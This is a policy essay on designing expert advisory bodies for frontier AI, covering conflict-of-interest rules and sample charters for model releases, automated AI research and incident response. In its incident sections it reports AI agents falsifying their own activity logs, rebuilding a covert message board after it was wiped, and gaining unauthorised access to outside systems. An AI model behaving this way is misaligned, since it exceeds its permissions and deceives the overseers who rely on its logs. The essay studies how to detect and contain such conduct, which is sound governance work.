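The philosopher Stephen Turner (2001), in *What is the Problem with Experts?*, separated two worries. The first is that expertise may create inequalities that turn rule by citizens into a sham. The second is that the state is supposed to stay neutral while citizens argue, yet it pays experts and gives their opinions special status. Turner later put the problem as a dilemma, quoted by Holst and Molander, in which "something has to give": either citizens do not really govern through discussions they can all follow, or nobody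 really has knowledge that most people cannot follow.

Turner nevertheless thought that expertise and liberal democracy could coexist in principle. Experts have authority only as long as the public accepts their claims, and the public often rejects them. The hard case is an expert whom officials trust but the public never gets to judge. An agenda-setting body that briefs ministers in private is such a case, which is a strong reason to require it to publish.

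Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, asked who should decide what scientists study. As Richardson explains, he rejected both leaving it to scientists and "vulgar democracy", meaning majority rule by untutored citizens. His alternative, "well-ordered science", starts from an imaginary procedure, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* sets out:

1. People with different preferences learn the relevant science, listen to one another and revise what they want.
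2. They list the issues they care about and give each a weight.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research would deliver the desired results.
4. A disinterested arbitrator draws up several possible agendas.
5. The deliberators vote.

Science is well ordered if researchers pursue the projects that this procedure would select. Nobody has to run the procedure, and Kitcher thought imitating it across a whole population would be "an extraordinarily bad idea".

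The remaining difficulty is knowing what the procedure would select. The deliberators have to represent every human perspective, including those of people not yet born, and produce a full list of projects with a level of support for each. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, argues that nobody can work out the result, so nobody can compare a real agenda with it. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and finds no good reason to adopt the ideal.

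Both criticisms seem right, but Kitcher's first step is still useful. Larroulet Philippi borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can recognise less discrimination as an improvement without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Similarly, a designer who can't check an agenda against the ideal one can still tell whether a change in membership adds an affected group that was unrepresented or gives the members better information.

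Pamuk's version of the objection applies to commissioned bodies too. The public expects advisers to be both neutral about values and useful, but she argues they can't fully be both. Advisers who describe only the chemistry of an acidified lake don't tell the public whether it is safe, but if they call the change "damage", they have made a value judgement for everybody else. She doubts that choosing committee members better would solve this, because a small group of highly educated specialists will never represent a country. She proposes treating a committee's report as the start of a public argument.

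### Do the usual replies work?

The most common reply is that elected officials still make the decision. *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* (Moore, 2020) describes how this is supposed to work. Voters tell their representatives how a problem affects them, and the representatives question the experts on the voters' behalf. Moore quotes the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that the person wearing the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of the repair.

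This is a good defence of a commissioned body, because its question came from an elected official. It works less well for an agenda-setting body, because a minister can reject a proposal but cannot weigh a problem that nobody has raised. If unions, companies, patients' groups and members of parliament can also raise subjects with the minister, the experts mostly add to the agenda. The objection is much stronger if the experts are the only channel, so a founding document should never make them the only one.

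Another reply is to let lay members help frame the questions. Moore cites a well-known case from Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated sheep pastures. Experts from the agriculture ministry failed to recognise local farmers' relevant knowledge. The farmers could not have measured the caesium, but they knew where their sheep grazed and how a hill farm works through the year.

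Such cases support choosing lay members for particular experience, but they don't show that just anyone would improve a technical discussion. Collins and Evans (2002) warned in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the push for wider participation could dissolve the boundary between experts and the public. For frontier AI, useful lay members might include a nurse whose hospital relies on AI agents, or a clerk whose job has changed because of them. Judging by the 2015 survey, non-scientists already sit on many British committees, but one lay person among 14 specialists will find it hard to change what the committee discusses. Three or four would have a better chance, especially with their own budget for briefings.

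In the 1960s and 1970s, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court", in which scientists would publicly defend opposing positions and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges. President Ford supported the idea, according to *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (Pamuk, 2022). Kantrowitz wanted the court to settle the facts and leave values until later, but Pamuk thinks this is impossible. In her version, a randomly selected jury of citizens hears both sides of a policy question, such as whether to have a strict lockdown, and chooses between them (Undark, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, 2022).

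*Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the doubts that jurors would arrive with preconceptions and that legislators could ignore the verdict. A bigger weakness is that the jury can only choose between two positions, so whoever picks them has the same kind of power as the Oregon school officials who could put a single budget to a vote.

Pamuk has better evidence for a more modest form of public argument, from one American committee at two times. In February 1976, after a small outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommended making a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The head of the Centers for Disease Control wanted mass vaccination, so he telephoned the members to find out whether they would oppose it, and none did. By the end of the year, 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. The pandemic never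 came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. Several members later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but policymakers had never heard this.

In 2020 the same committee met in public and posted recordings of its meetings. It proposed giving scarce Covid vaccines to essential workers before older people, partly because a larger share of the workers belonged to minorities. It described the difference in expected deaths as "minimal". Critics used the government's data to show that the plan would cause thousands of additional deaths, many of them among older people from minorities. The committee quickly moved people over 75 up the list.

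This is not a controlled comparison, since the two emergencies were very different and an open committee can also make mistakes. But in 2020 outsiders could find the value judgement behind a technical recommendation and get it changed within weeks. Pamuk also credits Independent SAGE, a rival group set up by British scientists, with pushing the official SAGE to publish more of its evidence, though others were demanding the same thing, so the group's share of the credit is hard to judge. She would like committees to publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does, but concedes that there is little evidence on how politicians would use them because so few committees have tried.

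The last reply is that citizens could set the terms before the experts start. Ireland has come closest to this. In 2016 its parliament asked an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends, and 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In the 2018 referendum 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. The similar figures suggest that the assembly was not far from public opinion, although the questions differed.

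Parliament chose the assembly's subject, so even there the citizens did not control the whole agenda. Five weekends is also far too long for a decision about one model's release, but it is reasonable for a judgement that will last for years, such as how much inconvenience honest users should accept to slow down attackers. An agenda-setting body could then use that judgement to choose its topics.

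### How the EU's red lines disappeared

None of these replies addresses the problem that many of the people who understand the newest frontier AI models work for the companies that sell them. An expert always has what Moore calls a divided loyalty, to a profession and to whoever pays. In frontier AI, whoever pays the expert often has a direct interest in the advice.

The European Commission faced this problem early, when it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines. According to slides by Thomas Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher and member of the group, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted lobbying associations as industry and put its total at 26, half the group.

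Metzinger told them that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online shop Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines". The guidelines published in April 2019 used neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and referred instead to concerns and tensions.

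Ursula Pachl, who represented the consumer organisation BEUC on the group, gave a similar account and blamed the head of Digitaleurope, a technology lobby, who declined to comment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger with other text that the group dropped, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", a debate about ethics that delays or replaces regulation, but in the same article he called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject (excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*).

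The fullest reply is in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission. The group adopted its text by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the rest. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissent, but nobody did. On the most controversial points, members' opinions often did not divide by type of employer. The final text kept the idea that some rights are absolute, and under it the use of an AI system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and in June 2019 the group recommended exploring binding rules for the uses that worried it most.

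In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Luciano Floridi, another member, answered the complaint that the guidelines were weak by arguing that they set a benchmark and would help shape later law.

Smuha's point about consensus is weaker than it looks. A consensus rule stops industry from adding a sentence that others reject, but it also lets a determined minority keep a sentence out, so it tends to remove text such as red lines. Her point about dissent is stronger. Metzinger could have published the original list as a dissenting opinion, and readers would have known what the group had considered and who had defended it.

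Later events partly support Floridi. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Elected legislators thus restored much of what the experts had deleted, although it took them five years and the Act does not cover military weapons. In the meantime, Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, criticized the group's June 2019 advice on grounds of framing, representation and expertise. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

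### A commission with chief executives as members

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda co-chair it. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* reports that the 44 founding members include the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, the president of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the presidents of Estonia and Iceland. Common Dreams also lists a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and officials from countries including Namibia, Nigeria and Singapore. It predicted that the public would be sceptical.

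The commission is an agenda-setting body. According to ITU's *About Us*, it has identified three focus areas for itself: trust in AI, access to it, and its use on global problems. It plans to revisit these priorities as the technology changes, and it issues "calls to action".

There is a reasonable case for including the executives. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and the companies can pay for data centres and training that many governments can't afford. If the aim is to collect funding pledges, the commission needs members who can make them. ITU modelled the commission on its Broadband Commission, which it credits with more than 15 years of mobilising investment.

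However, the commission's remit extends well beyond investment. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* (2026) lists the effects of concentrated computing power among the commission's subjects. Nvidia sells much of that computing power, and Amazon and Microsoft rent it out. Under "trust", the commission will examine how much intervention responsible AI development needs, and from whom, which amounts to asking companies how much regulation they should face. Neither the overview nor ITU's page about the commission sets out a rule on conflicts of interest. ITU could fix most of this by leaving regulation and market power to the UN's scientific panel, whose work the commission is supposed to complement, and limiting the executives to subjects on which they can commit money.

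### Four ways to handle a conflict of interest

| Remedy | What company staff may do | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nothing on the body | Agenda-setting bodies | Members may never learn what only staff know |
| Disclosure | Everything, once they have declared their interests | Small or indirect interests, such as an old grant | The interest can still influence the advice |
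| Recusal | Everything except work that affects their employer | A question about one company's model | General rules affect every developer |
| Witness status | Give evidence and answer questions, without voting or drafting | Both kinds of body | Members have to know what to ask |

The EU's scientific panel excludes employees of AI providers. This rule is simple, and outsiders can check it. Applied to the High-Level Expert Group, it would have removed the members who worked for AI providers, probably including Bergmann, who helped write the red lines. It would probably not have removed the head of Digitaleurope, whom Pachl blamed for deleting the red lines, because a lobby group does not provide AI systems itself. A rule meant to keep the industry's interests off a body therefore has to cover its lobby groups too.

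Disclosure is the easiest remedy and probably the most overrated. Floridi does it well in his article, stating that Google Europe had funded some of his research and was also a member of the expert group. Readers can take this into account, but they have no way of knowing by how much. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Advising a stranger about coins is not much like serving on a public panel with a reputation to protect, but the result is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

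Recusal works when the conflict is narrow. If a regulator asks a panel about an OpenAI model, a member from OpenAI can leave the room. A member from a rival should leave too, since rivals gain from a delay. If the question is where to set capability thresholds for all companies, every company member has to leave. Recusal hardly works on an agenda-setting body, because a member can influence the agenda by not mentioning a subject, and if the subject never comes up, there is no discussion to leave.

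Treating company staff as witnesses gives the body most of their knowledge while giving companies the least control over its advice. Staff explain how the models behave, members question them, and the members write the advice. Under this arrangement, the companies and their lobby groups could have argued against the red lines in 2019, in public if the group wished, but could not have edited them out. However, witnesses usually answer only the questions they are asked, often after talking to the company's lawyers. A body that relies on them therefore needs a few members who have recently worked on frontier models, have sold their shares and have agreed not to return to a developer for a year or two. It should also let company staff tell it in confidence which questions it has missed.

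An agenda-setting body should probably exclude current employees of developers and their lobby groups from membership, but hear them as witnesses. A commissioned body can be more flexible. If only six people understand a safeguard and four of them work for developers, it may be worth having one of the four estimate how long the safeguard will hold, with that person's name and employer printed next to the estimate.

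### Has one community set the agenda?

Bias can also come from sources other than company pay. Some critics believe that a community of researchers and donors worried about AI catastrophes has set the agenda for frontier AI, and that harms already happening get too little attention as a result. In March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the call focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored actual ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a strong interest in catastrophic risk, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices.

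Some decisions about scope fit the charge. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy and environmental impacts, and Tucker and colleagues noticed that the UN panel's emphasis matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. The UK AI Security Institute also stopped working on bias, but a minister announced that change, so the researchers were not solely responsible for it.

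The High-Level Expert Group is evidence on the other side, because the people worried about catastrophe lost there in 2019. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including systems intelligent enough to become independent of people. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, both ethicists, threatened to leave if it stayed, and the group cut it down to a hint in a footnote. Smuha confirms that members argued about this more than any other subject, until the last hour of the last meeting. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later. Nobody can show that keeping the section would have changed this, but what it warned about, which experts considered unrealistic in 2019, is now one of the main subjects of the EU's own scientific panel.

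Defenders can also point out that some bodies look beyond catastrophic risk. The UN panel's July report, for example, also covers everyday harms. Present harms often already have a regulator, such as a data protection authority or an equality commission, but no agency was responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control. Since the Hugging Face break-in, some of the dangers that critics called hypothetical in 2023 have begun to happen.

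Much of the dispute depends on whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other. Among the public, it apparently does not. In experiments with 10,800 people that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. A committee does face this tradeoff because it has a fixed number of meetings. If it can study six subjects a year and spends five on loss of control, only one remains for everything else.

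Kitcher's imaginary deliberators don't settle the matter either, because they include both people not yet born, who have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and people whom today's systems already harm, who could be invited to speak for themselves. The critics seem to be right about what bodies that deal only with frontier AI emphasize, but they have not shown that present harms get less attention overall as a result.

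A designer doesn't have to decide who is right. An agenda-setting body could reserve a third of its programme for harms that are already happening and a third for dangers that have not yet caused serious harm, and let its members decide how to use the rest. These proportions are a guess, as any quota would be. The body should also require members to disclose grants from foundations and campaigning groups, because a researcher whose whole laboratory depends on one donor's view of AI risk has an interest that readers should know about, whatever that view is.

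## Worked charters for three frontier AI decisions

A charter has to settle all the design choices together, from who sits on a body to when it closes. The three below are for a country whose regulator can delay a model's release and order a company to restrict a model. By the selection tests, the release decision needs a commissioned body, automated research needs an agenda-setting one, and an incident needs a commissioned body that can also convene itself. Every figure in the charters is a proposal, and some are little better than guesses.

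Two proposals from 2026 address similar issues. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to assess the largest developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publicly answer three questions about control, and sketches a body to judge the answers.

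### Releasing a model near a danger threshold

Suppose a company wants to release a new model in a month. The company's tests put the model just below the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

| Term | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The regulator | It can act on the answer, and the company has an interest in the wording |
| Question | Would the model stay within the regulator's published limits on misuse and unauthorised actions, under each release option? | The experts measure the danger, and the regulator decides how much is tolerable |
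| Members | Seven people from a standing list of 30, none of them employed by a developer | Recruiting from scratch could take the whole month |
| Information access | The final model with its safeguards on and off, and all the company's test results | Testers can't otherwise tell a weak model from a well-guarded one |
| Deadline | 21 days | This leaves the regulator a week to decide |
| Output | A range for each limit, with up to three answers if members disagree | A bare pass would hide how close the model came to failing |
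| Duty to respond | A published decision within 7 days, with release to vetted customers only until it appears | A late regulator then neither blocks the model nor lets it through |
| Own-initiative trigger | Any two members can report a danger outside the question, and the regulator must answer before full release | Testers may find something nobody listed |
| End date | The panel closes after the decision, and its finding lapses after 90 days or a substantial change to the model | New tools or further training can change what a model can do |

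The 28 days are close to what American politicians have proposed. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's June order plans a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, would require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, with a possible 30-day extension.

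That bill would also let the company deploy its model if the government missed the deadline. This puts useful pressure on officials, but it rewards a company for answering their questions slowly. If the company instead had to wait for the regulator's reply, the regulator could block a model by never replying. Releasing the model only to vetted customers until the regulator replies seems a fair compromise, except when the danger is that the model will escape control during use.

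A month may still be slow by 2026 standards. Anthropic's August risk report described the risk from its models as of 15 July. The company launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only 48 days after that date, and METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out in November. Unless the July assessment already covered an early version of Mythos 5.1, outsiders were checking one set of models when Anthropic released the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this *review debt*. They want each company to publish how long it took to build a model, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule for what the checkers must finish before the company takes its next step.

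Two weeks is fast enough for advice before a launch but can be too slow to help after one. If a company publishes a model's weights, people will have copied them long before the end of the two weeks the EU has to decide on a qualified alert. Six months is too slow in either case. A single interval is weak evidence of how often new models arrive, but if one arrived every 48 days, three more would come out between one six-monthly report and the next.

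The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to report at least every six months, and also within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

The bill's bigger problem is that assessors must judge whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing 1,000 deaths. That is one expected death, and a company could claim larger benefits for almost any popular model. The judgment depends on how much extra weight a catastrophe deserves, which an auditor has no special authority to decide. The Under Secretary could fix this by writing definite limits into the minimum requirements for assessments.

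### Limiting automated AI research

| Term | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Nobody for most topics. Parliament receives the advice, and ministers can fill up to a quarter of the programme | Nobody yet knows which question to ask |
| Scope | How far AI systems do the work of building their successors, including models that companies never release, and what could limit this | The strongest models work inside companies before anybody else sees them |
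| Members | Twelve: five who recently worked on frontier models, four from security, economics and law, and three lay members | People notice the problems their own work has taught them to look for |
| Information access | Monthly figures from every large developer, with a right to inspect the records behind them | Companies do not report these figures systematically now |
| Deadline | A first agenda in 60 days, then a short note every month and a full report every six months | The full reports alone would miss most of the change |
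| Output | Conditional advice, with a measurable tripwire for each proposed limit | Parliament can choose the aim and still act quickly |
| Duty to respond | 30 days for an urgent warning and 90 for a full report | Ministers need time for a proper answer, and the tripwires cover the wait |
| Own-initiative trigger | Any member can add a topic, and any four can publish a warning | A few specialists may see a danger before the others do |
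| End date | Three years, unless Parliament renews it | Members have time to learn the subject, and Parliament has to reconsider the scope |

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) identifies three figures that nobody reports systematically: the share of research done by AI systems, the amount of computing power used for experiments those systems direct, and the share of model improvements that comes from their ideas. Several companies report that AI writes most of their new code. But code is only part of research, and no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

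The body should get those three figures every month because they can change very fast. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research tasks rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the share grew at a constant rate, it rose by at least 72% a month (1.72⁶ ≈ 26) and was at most about 5% in May. Reports every six months would have shown only the February and August figures. Quarterly reports would also have shown the May figure, leaving three months to act before the share reached 26%. The FRONTIER Act already calls for large developers to provide a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule with the Under Secretary.

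Growth like this can't go on for long, since the share can't exceed 100%. But while it lasts, the share can grow fivefold during the 90-day wait for the government's reply, so the charter has tripwires. The body might propose that once AI systems do most of the work in 40% of a company's research tasks, a person must approve every large experiment. If the regulator has adopted this rule beforehand, it applies as soon as the company reaches that threshold, and the government then decides only whether to keep it.

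Similarly, stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a preset level, and Rosenbacke and colleagues use them as one of their models. They also warn that such a rule still leaves room for discretion, because somebody has to define and measure the trigger. A company could stay under 40% by splitting the work that people do into smaller tasks. The body should therefore keep the raw logs and publish every change in how it counts tasks.

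American legislators are moving towards something similar. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is adding disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author, has not yet agreed to the changes.

### The first 72 hours of an incident

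| Term | Proposal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A duty minister, with a named deputy | Somebody has to be able to decide at three in the morning |
| Question | Is it still happening, what can it reach, and which measure would contain it with the least damage? | The cause can wait |
| Members | Five people on call from the list of 30, changing weekly, with the company's engineers as witnesses | Each specialist is on call only one week in six |
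| Information access | Logs that the AI system could not alter, and a company engineer on the line within two hours | OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July |
| Deadline | A first answer in 4 hours, then updates at 24 and 72 hours | A rough answer is more useful while the minister can still contain the problem |
| Output | One page with what is known, what isn't, the measures in order of preference, and signs for other companies to look for | Other companies may have the same problem without knowing it |
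| Duty to respond | A recorded decision within an hour, and published reasons within 30 days | Writing up the reasons should not delay containment |
| Own-initiative trigger | Two on-call members, or the company's head of security, can start a call about any unexplained activity | OpenAI's engineers saw signs about two months before they understood them |
| End date | 72 hours, followed by a handover to a separate investigator | Members should not judge their own advice |

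The trigger is set low because of the Hugging Face case. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped the message board its agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting, so an adviser who took two weeks would have been describing a board that no longer existed.

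The reporting deadlines in the bills before Congress start too late for this kind of incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to report after learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI could have argued that its 72 hours began only in July. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for reporting and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it might not have covered the breach, which began during a test of an unreleased model.

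A low trigger will produce false alarms, but they will take little time. If the panel held 50 calls a year and each took five people four hours, they would take 1,000 hours in total, a bit more than half of one full-time job. The greater danger is that a minister who has sat through 40 false alarms stops answering the phone. Members could handle most calls themselves and bring in the minister only when they want a decision.

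The one-page answer should include signs that others can search for, as Anthropic's experience shows. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The incident panel would also fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. An assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. But the expert panels that the bill describes advise on assessors' licences, so the Secretary would have to find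 other experts to advise on whether to suspend a model, the most urgent decision in the bill.

### One body or two?

These charters require many of the same people and much of the same data, which is a good argument for a single body. Someone who spent three weeks testing a model in March could understand a June alarm about it within an hour, while a newcomer might need days. One archive of company secrets is also easier to protect than two.

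The drawback is that members would sometimes judge their own alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of alarms are correct and that people who raise an alarm always stand by it. The regulator would then learn nothing from their confirmation, and the chance that the alarm is correct would stay at 30%. A separate panel that confirmed 80% of correct alarms and 20% of mistaken ones would confirm 38% of all alarms (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). About 63% of the confirmed alarms would be correct (0.24 / 0.38), compared with about 10% of the rejected ones.

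The opposite bias may do more harm. Members who have cleared a model will be reluctant to raise an alarm about it later, because doing so would mean admitting a mistake. Nobody else can see the warnings they withhold, whereas people notice false alarms and complain.

Two separate bodies would avoid both problems. But they would compete for a small number of experts, and each might assume that the other was watching a particular danger. Members of a single body could instead alternate, answering questions one year and looking for new dangers the next. This would teach them both jobs, but a member who cleared a model in December could be responsible for raising the alarm about it in January.

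The best arrangement for a first attempt is probably one body with separate panels. The twelve members of the research panel would choose topics and raise alarms. If an alarm concerned a particular model, the regulator would ask seven people from the list of 30 to test it, excluding anyone who had cleared it before. The panels would share data and security staff, which would keep most of the speed. They would also share a chair and a budget, so each might avoid embarrassing the other. To reduce that risk, each panel should have its own lead drafter and its own right to publish.

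The investigation after an incident should still go to a different organisation, since the on-call members' advice may be part of what went wrong. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one model, a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board that could find causes and recommend changes but not enforce rules. Nobody would face liability because of its findings, which should make witnesses more candid. The board would need a majority vote to open a case, but an investigation should start automatically after an incident call that led to a containment order, so that nobody can vote to avoid an awkward case.

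### Licensed assessors and a judge of answers

The FRONTIER Act mostly separates the people who raise alarms from those who decide what to do about them. Assessors watch the company and report, while the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to stop anything. But the assessor who wrote a report also gives an opinion on whether the company's response is adequate. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment to check the findings, and should use a different assessor whenever the company disputes an alarm.

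Assessors have conflicting incentives. A company chooses and retains its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to please the company, although the Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest. But an assessor loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had pointed out the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. The safest course for an assessor may therefore be to recommend a fix for every conceivable problem, which could make the important one hard to find in a long list.

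Only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain an assessor. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office will be underpowered and points out that the Under Secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improve, companies can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

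Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The bill does fairly well on this point because it adds fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order.

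The body in *Who Can Say No?* would not examine models at all. It would judge companies' answers to three questions:

- Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An answer would count only if it named a person, gave a date and a number, and either described a stop that somebody had used or tested or admitted that nobody had used or tested one. Five to seven members would publish their first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers and update them every six months. The companies and investment funds being judged would have no seat.

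Eight weeks is reasonable here, though too long for a release decision or an incident, because the person who can stop a training run changes less often than what the models can do. The body should update the figures for the third question every month, however, because a company's figure would almost triple in eight weeks if automation grew at Anthropic's rate from earlier this year.

The funding rules may make the body hard to start. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the money, so it would need at least five, and it would need two years of funding before its first judgement. Rosenbacke and colleagues seem to accept this, since all they ask for now is that companies publish their answers, which each could do alone. They also want supervisors inside companies who can halt certain actions, first under a contract and eventually by law, and they admit that a company could withdraw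 from a contract just when it mattered most. (Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, as they disclose.)

Their test for answers is worth adopting whatever happens to the body. Before a release panel starts work, the company should name the person who can withdraw the model and give the date of the last shutdown test. The duty minister would then know whom to call in an incident.

### The review after one year

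After a year, an outsider such as the national audit office should review the body. No single count is enough, because each can mislead.

| What to count | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused, with reasons | Badly written requests, or members who avoid hard subjects | A body that refuses every hard question will have few mistakes |
| Matters raised unasked | Whether members really use their own-initiative power | Members can pad the list with trivia |
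| Response times on both sides | Which deadlines were unrealistic | A fast reply can be empty |
| Warnings later borne out | Whether members notice real dangers | A warning that leads to action may prevent the event it predicted |
| Decisions changed after a challenge | Whether anyone listened while it still mattered | Officials may start with a bad plan so that they can be seen to change it |

The last measure comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who consider it more informative than how often somebody stopped a system. Frequent stops might mean the supervisors are alert, or that the company's earlier checks are poor.

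The share of advice that the government followed is easy to count, but it is a poor way to judge an advisory body. Suppose one body makes 20 recommendations and the government follows 18, of which it had already planned 17. Another makes ten and the government follows four, none of them planned. The first scores 90% but changed one decision, while the second scores 40% and changed four. A body that knew it would be judged this way would soon learn to recommend what ministers already wanted. The score also falls when a minister rejects good advice and rises when one accepts bad advice.

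Judging a body's warnings takes more than a year. If a body correctly gives each of four independent events a 10% chance of happening within the year, there is still about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of them happens. Each warning should therefore state a probability, a date and what would show it to be wrong, and the reviewer should add to the record every year.

The reviewer should also list the year's serious incidents that the body did not warn about, and find out why. If members lacked the information, the access clause needs changing. If they knew but could not get the matter onto the agenda, the own-initiative trigger is too strict. If nobody thought of it, the body probably needs different members.
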